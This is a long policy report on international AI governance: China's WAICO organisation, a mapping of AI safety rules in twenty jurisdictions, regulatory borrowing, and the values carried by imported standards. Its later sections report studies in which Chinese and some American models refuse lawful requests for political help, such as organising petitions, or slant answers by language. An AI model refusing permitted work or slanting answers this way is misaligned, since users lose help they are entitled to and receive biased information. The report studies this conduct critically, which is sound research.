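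Signing the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization does not yet bind a country, and the agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, making China the first signatory to do so. Three days later, the foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation into operation, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

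Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement's main articles.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 3 | Civilian AI only; members build capacity, match suppliers with buyers, and align rules and technical standards |
| 5 and 6 | A Council makes decisions and elects a chairperson every year; a Secretariat carries out the work |
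| 7 | Two-thirds of members must attend; they decide by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those voting |
| 9 | Members pay according to their contribution class; companies and others may give money if the Council approves |
| 10 | Any state may apply, and the Council approves applications |
| 15 | The agreement takes effect after three ratifications |
| 17 | A member may leave with at least a year's notice |

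China and Lesotho each have one vote in the Council. If all 38 signatories ratify, 26 members must attend a meeting, and 18 of 26 votes could pass a decision if consensus fails. With only three members, two could hold a meeting and pass anything they agreed on. The Council still has to adopt rules of procedure and a scale of contributions, so a smaller state that wants to influence either has a reason to ratify early.

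China may gain more influence through funding than through its vote. The agreement lets the Council accept contributions from governments, companies and individuals, as long as these do not distort the organisation's purposes. A small secretariat in Shanghai would probably find Chinese experts and funding easiest to obtain.

#### What it can do about technical standards

The agreement mentions technical standards in one of its listed functions, where members are to "align and coordinate" them along with development strategies and governance rules. This could mean anything from comparing documents to writing a common text. No listed function involves certifying products or inspecting companies. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the United Nations would find them hard to ignore.

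Accounts published since the signing differ in how much they emphasise standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among the organisation's main functions. SESEC, which tracks Chinese standards for Europe, does not include it among the organisation's three work priorities, which it lists as building capacity, matching suppliers with buyers, and supporting the United Nations.

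Whether a WAICO standard could pass the WTO's openness test depends partly on how the Council handles applications. WAICO is open to all states, but if the Council can reject a country, the organisation closely resembles the dolphin treaty that failed the test. Another problem is that some WTO members, such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, are not states. An opponent would probably point to Taiwan, but Taiwan is not a member of ISO either, and most governments accept ISO standards as international.

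The matching platform could spread Chinese standards by itself. If Lesotho asked for software that recognises crop diseases, the suppliers on offer would mostly be Chinese, because most WAICO members have little AI industry and the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea have not joined. The software would come with its supplier's data formats and whatever safety testing the supplier had done. SESEC calls it an open question whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or lead to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

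So far, WAICO's members have mainly held meetings. The day after the signing, China's planning agency and foreign ministry met with the signatories, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026). Chinese officials presented their country's experience in developing and governing AI, proposed areas for cooperation and asked for suggestions. The Council cannot adopt a standard until the agreement takes effect.

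### Equal voice, access and dependence

Chinese officials argue that a few rich countries and companies decide the rules for everyone else. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presented WAICO at the opening of the July conference in Shanghai as an answer to the "call of the Global South", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said there that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xi also warned that unequal access to AI could cause "new historical injustices", according to Lim and Wen.

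The complaint about representation is justified, because few African states take part in the ISO and IEC committees or had a say in the Council of Europe's convention. Thirteen African states have signed WAICO's agreement. But signing an agreement is weaker evidence of influence than changing its text, and Magliveras writes that China alone devised the project and has so far carried it out. The first contested vote in WAICO's Council will be a better test of equality than the membership list.

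Chinese developers have done more for access than China's diplomats have. Sunflower's developers could use Qwen without a treaty, and free weights are useful to a poor country whatever the motive for releasing them. But access to a model doesn't give a country the ability to check it. To find out whether a model refuses harmful requests in Luganda, somebody in Uganda will probably have to test it. WAICO's training programmes could help with that if they covered testing as well as how to use AI.

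Critics worry most about dependence. The evidence for it is strongest in infrastructure, where parts, software and training all come from one supplier, and weaker for open-weight models, which a user can keep or replace. The problem also arises with suppliers outside China. The launch of one of Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers was delayed while the country waited for an American licence for the chips, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

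The other worry is that Chinese standards make state control of information and public spaces seem normal. The best evidence is in the products and drafts, such as DeepSeek's refusals and the ITU draft on classifying faces. It is harder to show that a standard caused a government to control its people more. Uganda, for example, did not need the ITU drafts to buy Huawei cameras.

SESEC notes that WAICO upholds respect for national sovereignty, which would protect from other members' pressure a government that uses AI to watch its critics. The same principle would let a member refuse China's content rules. A government that wanted strict tests for dangerous capabilities could also appeal to the principle, but that would not help it get the developer's cooperation.

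## Which safety requirements smaller states have adopted

Governments outside the United States and China have written a lot about AI since 2023, but few of their texts impose any obligations on developers. The best evidence is a mapping by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, of what twenty jurisdictions had written about general-purpose AI by 30 July.

### How the researchers counted

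The sample covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. The researchers searched statutes, official guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills, and kept 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or responded to its particular risks. They sorted the relevant clauses, which they call provisions, into four areas ranging from a model's development to accidents.

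| Area | What a rule in this area does | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Makes someone look for ways a model could cause serious harm | Fewer than a quarter of provisions send the result to an authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Makes someone test a model or check claims about it | 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans a use, an ability or a result, or makes someone watch for serious incidents | 56 percent of the 127 bans say nothing about who would notice a breach |
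| Serious incident reporting | Makes someone report serious harm | 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a penalty |

The database also records which rules are missing. For each jurisdiction, a researcher searched the official sources with a fixed list of terms, and an outside expert reviewed the result. If neither found a rule in one of the four areas, the database lists a confirmed absence. If the search was incomplete, it marks the area as uncertain. Most trackers list only existing laws, so readers cannot tell whether a country has no reporting duty or whether nobody looked. The database has 205 confirmed absences, 78 of them in incident reporting. A few may be mistakes, since the team relied on AI translation for documents in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean.

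### Many rules, few duties

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. Germany is included only because EU law applies there, since its own documents cover two areas. But only 85 of the 382 provisions in the database (22 percent) are in binding law, and 44 of those are from the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

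Most of the evaluation rules leave the work to the organisation that built or uses the AI. Of the 136 rules, ninety provide for self-assessment and only thirty allow for an independent party. Most also specify a type of test but not a passing result, so a firm could satisfy a demand for "safety testing" by choosing an easy test.

According to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The detailed results, however, classify Article 30 of South Korea's AI act as a binding duty that applies to developers. The discrepancy is probably because Article 30 tells companies to make an effort to get certain systems verified, which is weaker than requiring them to test those systems. This matters little for smaller states, since none in the sample has even a duty that weak in force.

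Bans are more common than binding tests, but most cover how people use AI. Of the 127 bans, 90 target a use, 24 an ability of the system, and 13 a harmful result. Inspectors can test for an ability before a model's release but can only punish a forbidden use after it happens. Only one ban in the sample concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Governments have found it easiest to ban things like fake sexual images of children, where criminal law already covered the same conduct without AI.

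Anton Leicht, a policy writer who doubts that these countries can bind American developers, recommends roughly this pattern. Schwab and colleagues conclude that most of the jurisdictions already do in effect what he recommends. That does not prove the advice right, since a government may regulate uses because it thinks this protects people best or because users are the only parties it can reach.

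### Singapore, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa

The averages hide large differences among the smaller economies.

| | Risk assessment | Evaluation | Prohibitions | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Voluntary | Voluntary | Some binding | Recommended |
| Kenya | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding | Planned |
| Chile | Unpassed bill | Unpassed bill | Unpassed bill | None |
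| Nigeria | Unpassed bill | Unpassed bill | None | None |
| Peru | None | None | Binding criminal law | None |
| South Africa | None | None | None | None |

Singapore has published the most practical guidance. Its AI Verify testing framework lists specific attacks that testers should try, which few governments' toolkits do, and a 2026 starter kit explains how to test applications built on language models. Both are voluntary. The government's only firm promise is to test the most capable models itself. Singapore also recommends that companies report serious incidents, but has not defined what counts as serious.

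Kenya appears in every column although it has a national strategy, a code of practice and a bill but no binding law on general-purpose AI. Its entry for incident reporting is a promise in the 2025 strategy to set up a reporting channel. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, and the researchers found nothing else there that met their test.

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding duties on developers in the sample, while Japan, Canada and Singapore prefer voluntary methods. Schwab and colleagues leave open whether countries with less of an AI industry are more ambitious regulators. If they are, one possible reason is that fewer AI companies there lobby against strict bills. It is also easy to put strict duties in a bill, and none of the four bills has passed.

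### What the mapping leaves out

The sample includes no low-income countries. The researchers chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from the results. Countries that cannot afford to send anyone to standards meetings probably have fewer AI rules than Kenya, though the mapping can't confirm this. The sample also omits Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which both passed general AI laws in late 2025.

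The researchers left out defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret. They also left out companies' voluntary commitments and most laws that apply to AI but don't specifically address general-purpose models. South Africa's row of blanks therefore doesn't mean the country has no protections. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes South Africa as having a data protection law, an information regulator and established bank supervisors, all of which can restrain a bank that uses AI badly.

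The scale came largely from the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7, so the EU unsurprisingly scores highest. A country that protected people in a very different way might score zero.

The database's largest omission is enforcement. It records what a document says, but the researchers did not check whether companies file reports or regulators read them. Non-binding guidance can also work like a binding rule. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although the database contains no binding Japanese law.

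### Four texts compared

The South Korean, Chilean, Kenyan and Nigerian texts draw on different regulatory models. South Korea is larger and richer than most of the states discussed here, but it and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the sample that have enacted general duties for developers of general-purpose AI models.

| | South Korea | Chile | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Framework Act (2025) and Enforcement Decree (2026) | Government bill (2024) | Artificial Intelligence Bill (2026) | Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill (2025) |
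| Status | In force | Stalled | In committee | In committee |
| What developers must do | Assess and manage risks | Assess risks and test | Assess risks and test | Assess risks and test |
| Who enforces | Science ministry | Data protection agency | A new AI commissioner | Existing regulator |

#### South Korea

Like the EU's law, the Korean law uses the computing power used in training to identify the most capable models. But Korea's decree sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's, and covers only models that are also state of the art and capable of serious harm. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore falls under the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's.

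Korea's provisions also cover different risks from the EU's Code of Practice. They refer to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but not to weapons or loss of human control, which the Code names. Neither the act nor the decree requires developers to report serious incidents, although the government was consulting on a notice that may partly address this. The act also caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a large developer.

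#### Chile

Chile's bill is the closest to the EU text. One of two Chilean experts the researchers consulted described the government's latest version as closely modelled on the AI Act. The bill's four testing provisions bind both developers and the businesses that use AI, and it bans some practices. It does not require anyone to send a risk assessment to an authority. It defines general-purpose AI as a system rather than a model. A duty on a system can fall on the company that assembles the product, so a Chilean firm that builds a chatbot on an American model could end up responsible for abilities it did not create and cannot inspect.

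Universities, companies and civil society groups opposed the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Both experts expected the bill to go no further in its present form.

#### Kenya

Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. This would be unusual, since Schwab and colleagues found only four specially created AI bodies with such powers on paper, and the Kenyan one does not exist yet. The bill would also have a regulator approve the auditors who check AI systems, an arrangement Kenya could take from financial regulation. The harms the bill covers include environmental damage.

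An earlier Kenyan proposal, the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023, would instead have set up a professional society and required licences, according to Okolo and Raji (2026) in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. Critics thought it narrow and hard to enforce. The text of the newer bill addresses the enforcement problem, though parliament would still have to pay for the commissioner's staff.

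#### Nigeria

Nigeria's 2025 bill also relies on approved auditors, and it would require a minister to publish a yearly compliance report. It contains no bans on general-purpose AI and does not require incident reporting. Its definition covers generative AI by what it produces, such as text or images, and does not mention a model's capability, so the same rule could apply to a small image generator and a model able to plan a cyberattack.

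Nigeria's National Assembly was already considering other AI bills, and in December 2024 the House of Representatives gave a second reading to four that it had combined. Okolo and Raji examined one, which requires risk assessment and sets penalties but does not sort AI into risk levels as the EU does. Its drafters therefore did not simply copy the well-known European model.

### Copying or coincidence?

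A smaller state's law may resemble a large power's because its drafters copied it, or because both groups of drafters solved the same problem in the same way. Knowing which happened helps predict which rules will spread next. No single piece of evidence is enough to tell, but several together can be.

Reused wording is the most direct evidence of copying, provided the wording is unusual. Suppose that eight in ten laws copied from the EU would contain the common OECD definition of AI, as would five in ten laws written independently. Finding the definition in a new law would then multiply the odds that it was copied by only 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. The EU's credit-scoring rules include a much more unusual exception for software that detects financial fraud. If eight in ten copied laws but only one in fifty independent laws had this exception, finding it would multiply the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.02, or 40.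 Researchers should therefore look for odd exceptions and even mistakes, which drafters rarely come up with independently.

Timing can rule out copying but cannot prove it. Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024, after the EU's negotiators had settled their text, so it could have used that text. Brazil's bill dates from May 2023, when only drafts of the EU law were public. If Brazil's bill resembles the final EU version on a point missing from those drafts, the resemblance must come from a later amendment or have another explanation.

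Stated sources help trace influence when they exist. Of the 101 documents in the mapping, 36 name another document in the database, and eight of those refer to the EU's AI Act or its 2026 amendment. But the database includes documents from the EU itself, France and Germany, so these counts are weak evidence of influence abroad. Interviews provide some of the missing evidence, as in Chile.

Advisers can bring a regulatory model from one country to another without the text of the law showing it. To trace a bill's origins, a researcher would want to know who paid for the consultants, which foreign officials ran the workshops and whether an early draft was a translation. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy drew on dozens of experts from across the continent, which is a reason to expect local content.

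A common origin is the explanation for similar wording that researchers most easily miss. The Council of Europe's convention uses the OECD's definition of AI, and the EU also took account of that definition. Fourteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping belong to the OECD's partnership on AI, and sixteen support the G7's process for advanced AI. Two governments can therefore end up with the same sentence without either having read the other's law.

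The source of Korea's threshold is hard to identify. The EU's AI Act also measures computing power, but Korea's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> matches California's law, signed four months before the Korean decree, and a 2023 American executive order that President Trump later revoked. Korea may have borrowed the method from the EU and the number from the United States, or its officials may have chosen a round number high enough to exempt Korean companies.

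The African Union's strategy is a clearer case of partial borrowing. Okolo and Raji report that it shares some language with the EU's Act but divides risks differently, into environmental risks, risks from particular systems, risks to the structure of society, and risks to African values. The environmental category reflects the continent's experience of pollution from mining and oil, and includes electronic waste and data centres' use of water. The strategy is not binding, so any effect depends on national laws.

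Outside Korea, governments in the sample have adopted the EU law's category of high-risk uses, but none has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Lawmakers can adapt a list of risky uses, such as hiring and credit, to their existing institutions. A duty to test models requires specialists, access to the model and some power over its developer, which copying the law does not provide.

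### What it takes to enforce a rule

Governments have usually assigned AI supervision to existing bodies. The mapping lists 144 supervisory bodies, and about four in five existed before they began working on AI. Eleven jurisdictions have a specialised body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

An existing regulator can be effective if companies depend on it. In February 2026, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance that banks should have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not a law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Businesses resisted at first, but according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. This protection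 is modest, and a more ambitious bill is still in Congress.

These regulators are limited to the companies and harms they already handle. A central bank can make a bank test its chatbot, but it has no power over the foreign developer of the underlying model. Rules requiring reports of data leaks or suspicious payments would not apply if someone used the same model to disable a hospital's computers without stealing data.

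A smaller state could also rely on the EU for enforcement. Iradukunda, who argued that the Code of Practice works as a worldwide baseline, suggests that a country keep a database of serious incidents, sort them by the harms listed in the Code and share them with the EU's AI Office. The Office can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw it in Europe. A Kenyan report could therefore lead to an investigation that Kenya has no power to open, though even a successful case would guarantee changes only in Europe. Iradukunda admits that the Office is short of resources and that the richer partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda.

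#### Costs for firms and regulators

Okoro and Radeljić compare how the EU's AI law would affect businesses in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They work from documents and hypothetical cases, so they can show where costs arise but not how large they are. They also treat the duties for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed, as already in force.

In one case, a fintech company sells credit scores to a European bank and may count as the provider of a high-risk system. Fraud-detection software sold to the same bank would not fall into the credit-scoring category. Existing privacy and banking rules would help the company organise its records, but not work out which role it has. Even if the law did not apply, the bank could write similar requirements into the contract.

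In another case, an African bank buys AI from a European vendor and uses the results only in Africa, which alone does not bring the bank under the EU's law. The bank needs the vendor's test results, list of limitations and notices of changes, but may have no right to them beyond what it negotiates. If it cannot get enough information, the paper advises it to restrict how it uses the product or formally accept the risk. An African regulator could help by requiring banks to obtain these documents when they buy AI. Vendors that have already prepared them for Europe could provide them at little extra cost.

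The burden is heaviest for small suppliers, because every customer asks its own questions. If a company in Nairobi has five European customers and each sends a questionnaire that takes 40 hours to answer, the company spends 200 hours. If its trade association agreed on one questionnaire with the customers, the company would spend about 60 hours: 40 on the shared questionnaire and perhaps four on each customer's extra questions. Okoro and Radeljić recommend shared tools like this. They would also ask every organisation for only a few basic steps, such as listing the AI it uses and naming a person responsible for each system, and save the expensive checks for risky uses.

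Companies that have paid to comply abroad sometimes come to support the same rule at home, because it makes their local competitors pay too. This is one way an EU rule could become law in a country such as Guatemala, which has no AI law. It is unclear whether Guatemala would enforce such a rule. It adopted a cybersecurity strategy in 2018 and set up a national committee to coordinate it, but has struggled to carry it out for lack of money, infrastructure and political will. An AI law would need the same specialists, who are scarce.

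### Joining both sides

Smaller states can also take different things from different powers. Kazakhstan, with about 21 million people, has gone furthest in doing so. In June 2026 its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington to join the American-led Pax Silica. Three weeks later he went to Shanghai to sign the agreement founding WAICO, according to ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

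Kazakhstan has a lot to offer the United States and China, including minerals that the AI industry needs and cheap electricity for data centres. It has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, and Kazakh officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. According to RUSI, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". He wants technology from both countries and a say in the rules.

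*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a leaked State Department letter warned 35 partner countries in August that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The department later said publicly that a trusted partner in Pax Silica could not be "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision" for AI. Kazakhstan could argue that signing WAICO's agreement is not substantive engagement, at least until it ratifies the agreement or votes for a WAICO standard. In November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the country as involved with both the American and Chinese camps.

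Whether joining both is wise depends on how seriously Kazakhstan should take the warning. If WAICO membership were worth $100 million to it and losing access to American chips would cost $5 billion, joining both would pay only if the chance of being cut off as a result were below 2 percent. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" but called her country's position "very precarious". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers the position stronger. He argues that China needs third countries to build a coalition, which gives power to "swing countries" that could go either way.

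Kazakhstan's hedging has so far been about chips, investment and influence, and neither group has given it a test that AI models must pass. Belonging to both could even make a common safety rule harder to adopt, if each power saw using the other's test as disloyal. A country that buys American chips and runs Chinese models on them also has to satisfy both governments' export rules and keep the chips and models working together.

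RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* calls Kazakhstan the only country in both groups. Voronoi's infographic *The AI Cold War* (2026) says that a handful of states have joined both, and lists Chile in Pax Silica and Indonesia in WAICO. The infographic is not reliable, since it lists Vietnam as undecided a month after Vietnam signed WAICO's agreement. If it is right about Chile, the country has looked to the EU for its AI bill and to the United States for its supply chains, and neither has objected.

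Like Kazakhstan, Indonesia has minerals that both powers want, above all nickel. If it did sign with WAICO, it has hedged in a different way, by also concluding a trade agreement with the United States. The agreement has not exempted it from the chip licences that the United States introduced in November.

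## Whose values an imported standard carries

Governments that deal with both American and Chinese suppliers, as Kazakhstan's does, mostly worry about who could cut off their chip supply. They have less reason to notice the moral choices in the rules and models they import. The people who write a standard have to decide what counts as harm, and people in another country might decide differently.

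### Where values enter a technical document

Some requirements, such as the width of a plug, involve almost no moral judgement, but others depend on what their writers decided about harms, complaints, tests and secrecy. A country that adopts a foreign standard for software that screens job applicants, for example, also adopts its writers' decisions on these matters.

If the standard covers discrimination by race and sex but not by clan, hiring software that marks down applicants from one clan still complies. If only employers can complain to the supplier, rejected applicants have no remedy. If suppliers can keep test results secret, journalists can't check them.

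The values in a standard's choice of test are the hardest to spot. Suppose software judges 95 percent of 900 English-language applications correctly, but only 60 percent of 100 applications in a minority language. Its overall accuracy is 91.5 percent, so it would pass a standard that requires 90 percent overall but fail one that requires 90 percent in each language.

More than a hundred experts agreed on priorities for AI safety research in the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, but they left out policy. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, replies that culture and politics shape what people mean by "safety" and "risk", and therefore the purpose of the technical research.

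### One chatbot under three sets of rules

Suppose a welfare ministry in a country of five million wants a chatbot that answers questions about child benefit and, in a later version, recommends whether a family qualifies. The ministry compares the EU's AI Act, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, and China's generative AI rules.

For the first version, the AI Act requires little beyond telling people they are talking to a machine. The second is high-risk because it helps a public body decide who gets benefits. Once the high-risk rules apply, the supplier's duties will include letting officials overrule the system, and the ministry will have to assess the system's effect on people's rights before using it. A mother whose claim fails can ask for an explanation, and anybody who thinks the ministry has broken the Act can complain to a regulator.

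NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary procedure in which officials assign responsibilities, work out whom an AI system could affect, choose ways to measure the risks and decide how to respond. It names qualities to aim for, including reliability, security, privacy and fairness, but it sets no pass marks and gives the people affected no rights. The result depends on how careful a ministry is, since it could use the framework to design a stricter test than the EU requires or go through the same steps and test very little.

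Under the Chinese rules, the supplier is responsible for what the chatbot says. It would have to test the chatbot with the question banks and register before launch, although most of the questions have nothing to do with child benefit. Users can complain to the supplier or to the authorities. The supplier must report users who break the law with the chatbot and explain its training data to inspectors who ask.

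| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | To health, safety and fundamental rights | Those the ministry identifies, with suggestions | To the state, society and users |
| Who may complain | Anyone, to a regulator | The framework creates no right | Users, to the company or the authorities |
| What the supplier must test | Accuracy and security, if high-risk | Whatever the ministry chooses | Fixed question banks with pass marks |
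| Political answers | No specific rule for this chatbot | No rule | Must refuse forbidden content |
| What the authorities can obtain | Documents, and source code for a stated reason | Nothing | Training data details and reports on users |

All three sets of rules promote security and reliability and encourage or require some form of labelling. A ministry that protected its files, checked the chatbot's answers on benefit rates and told users they were talking to a machine would meet much of each. Yang finds further overlap in China's 2021 ethical norms, which cover transparency, bias and misuse. A Chinese draft rule of December 2025 on chatbots that imitate people would require a human to take over when a user mentions suicide, a requirement any country could copy.

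The three differ most when the mother asks how to organise a petition about late payments. Neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework has a rule on how the chatbot should answer. A supplier under Chinese rules has to consider whether the answer could undermine "social stability", which the 2023 rules forbid. Yang adds that words in those rules such as "positive" and "healthy" offer little guidance to regulators outside China.

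The United States sets its policy on political content outside the NIST framework. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The same month, the president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy on companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions, according to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026). A country that follows American practice therefore has to decide which of these policies to copy.

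The ministry's choice of supplier may affect foreign governments' access to its data more than its choice of standard does. Chinese law requires companies to support intelligence work, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in a June report that Chinese AI systems abroad give Chinese intelligence agencies more opportunities to spy (CNAS 2026). American law can also require American cloud companies to hand over data they store in other countries. The ministry could largely avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own servers, though it would still get any political bias from the model's training.

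### How models answer political questions

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested requests similar to the mother's petition. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same request could concern China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The table gives the percentage of English-language requests that models refused.

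| Developers | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Moonshot's Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese, it sent the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise support for a government, compared with 23.6 percent of requests to express support. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors worried more about people organising than about criticism.

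The results on foreign democracies are the most relevant to the mother. Chinese models refused about a quarter of these requests, and American models refused none. The cities included Washington and Atlanta, so a petition in Nairobi might get a different response.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the other models at most 2.8 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The Chinese model that refused least was released before China's 2023 rules took effect. This suggests that the rules had an effect but does not prove it, since that model was also developed at a university.

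Those models date from 2023 and early 2025, and refusal now seems less important. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked current models hundreds of open questions in five languages. DeepSeek's latest model often refused, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions. Some criticised the government. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed documented abuses. Liu and colleagues probably found more refusals because they asked for help with political activity, whereas Ozerov mostly asked for information and opinions.

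Ozerov's scoring also reflects particular values. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sides with government authority. A researcher in Beijing or Nairobi might classify some answers differently.

#### The effect of language

The US centre that tests AI models, then called CAISI, found in November 2025 that an earlier Kimi model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese. The figure was 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic results are fairly reassuring for a ministry in Peru or Jordan, although the centre is part of the US government, which competes with China. Ozerov found the same gap between Chinese and English. Telling a Chinese model that it worked for a US company also generally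 made it less pro-China, so a buyer can change some of a model's political behaviour with one sentence.

Part of the explanation is the text that models learn from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of web pages that developers use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

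After extra training on 6,400 scripted articles, Llama 2, an American open-weight model, gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Commercial models showed a similar difference between languages. When nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in different languages, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3 percent of the time.

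The effect extends beyond China. For 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language, the researchers compared models' answers in that language with their answers in English. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a chatbot could repeat the Turkmen government's views in Turkmen without anyone intending it.

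#### What American models avoid

For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), researchers asked ten models for material such as protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. Meta funds the board to review its content decisions, and Meta's models were among those tested. Five of the six developers were American and the sixth was DeepSeek. All requests came from an Australian internet address, according to the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want*.

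The Oversight Board found that top AI models refused, on average, 14 percent of requests about countries that permit criticism and 34 percent of those about countries that restrict it, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported that Claude would make a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles, but not against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The board could not determine the cause, but suggested biases in the training data or companies' caution about legal risks.

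A model may apply something like Thailand's law protecting its king to a user in Chile who wants to protest outside the Thai embassy, even though no American standard requires it to.

Models' willingness to help also depends on the kind of request. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested nineteen models on 50 well-founded claims critical of China. Ten of the models were nearly as willing to help with these as with harmless political claims, and Claude Opus 5 was more willing to help with the claims about China (83 percent) than with the harmless ones (70 percent). Claude thus seems more cautious about attacks on certain leaders than about unwelcome facts about their countries.

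American models also differ from one another. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how positively 19 models described 3,991 politically prominent people, and found significant differences over progressive values even among the American models. A ministry that buys an American model gets one company's choices, which may change with the next version.

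#### Performance in local languages

A model can also serve some people worse than others without expressing any opinion. CAISI's 2025 comparison included a general knowledge test in 14 languages, among them Swahili and Yoruba. GPT-5 got 87.7 percent right, the Chinese model Kimi 83.2 percent, and OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, 77.7 percent. A ministry that wanted to run its own copy could not have used GPT-5, so it would have had some reason to choose Kimi over gpt-oss despite Kimi's political slant.

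As with the software that screens job applicants, these averages could hide a language in which a model does much worse.

### Are European rules universal or imposed?

Defenders of EU rules can argue that a mother whose claim is rejected by an automated system probably wants an explanation, and an official who can overrule the system, whether she lives in Lisbon or Lusaka. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy and forbids discrimination. On this view, the AI Act mostly gives her practical ways to claim rights that her government has already accepted, and rejecting it because it is European would put national pride ahead of her interests.

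Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that the spread of EU rules does not show that people agree with them. Meta changed its data systems because it earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and regulators there had fined it more than €2.5 billion. Mei and Broyde accuse Bradford, who named this spread the Brussels effect, of mistaking such compliance for moral approval. This seems partly unfair, since her five conditions for the effect explain compliance mainly by market power.

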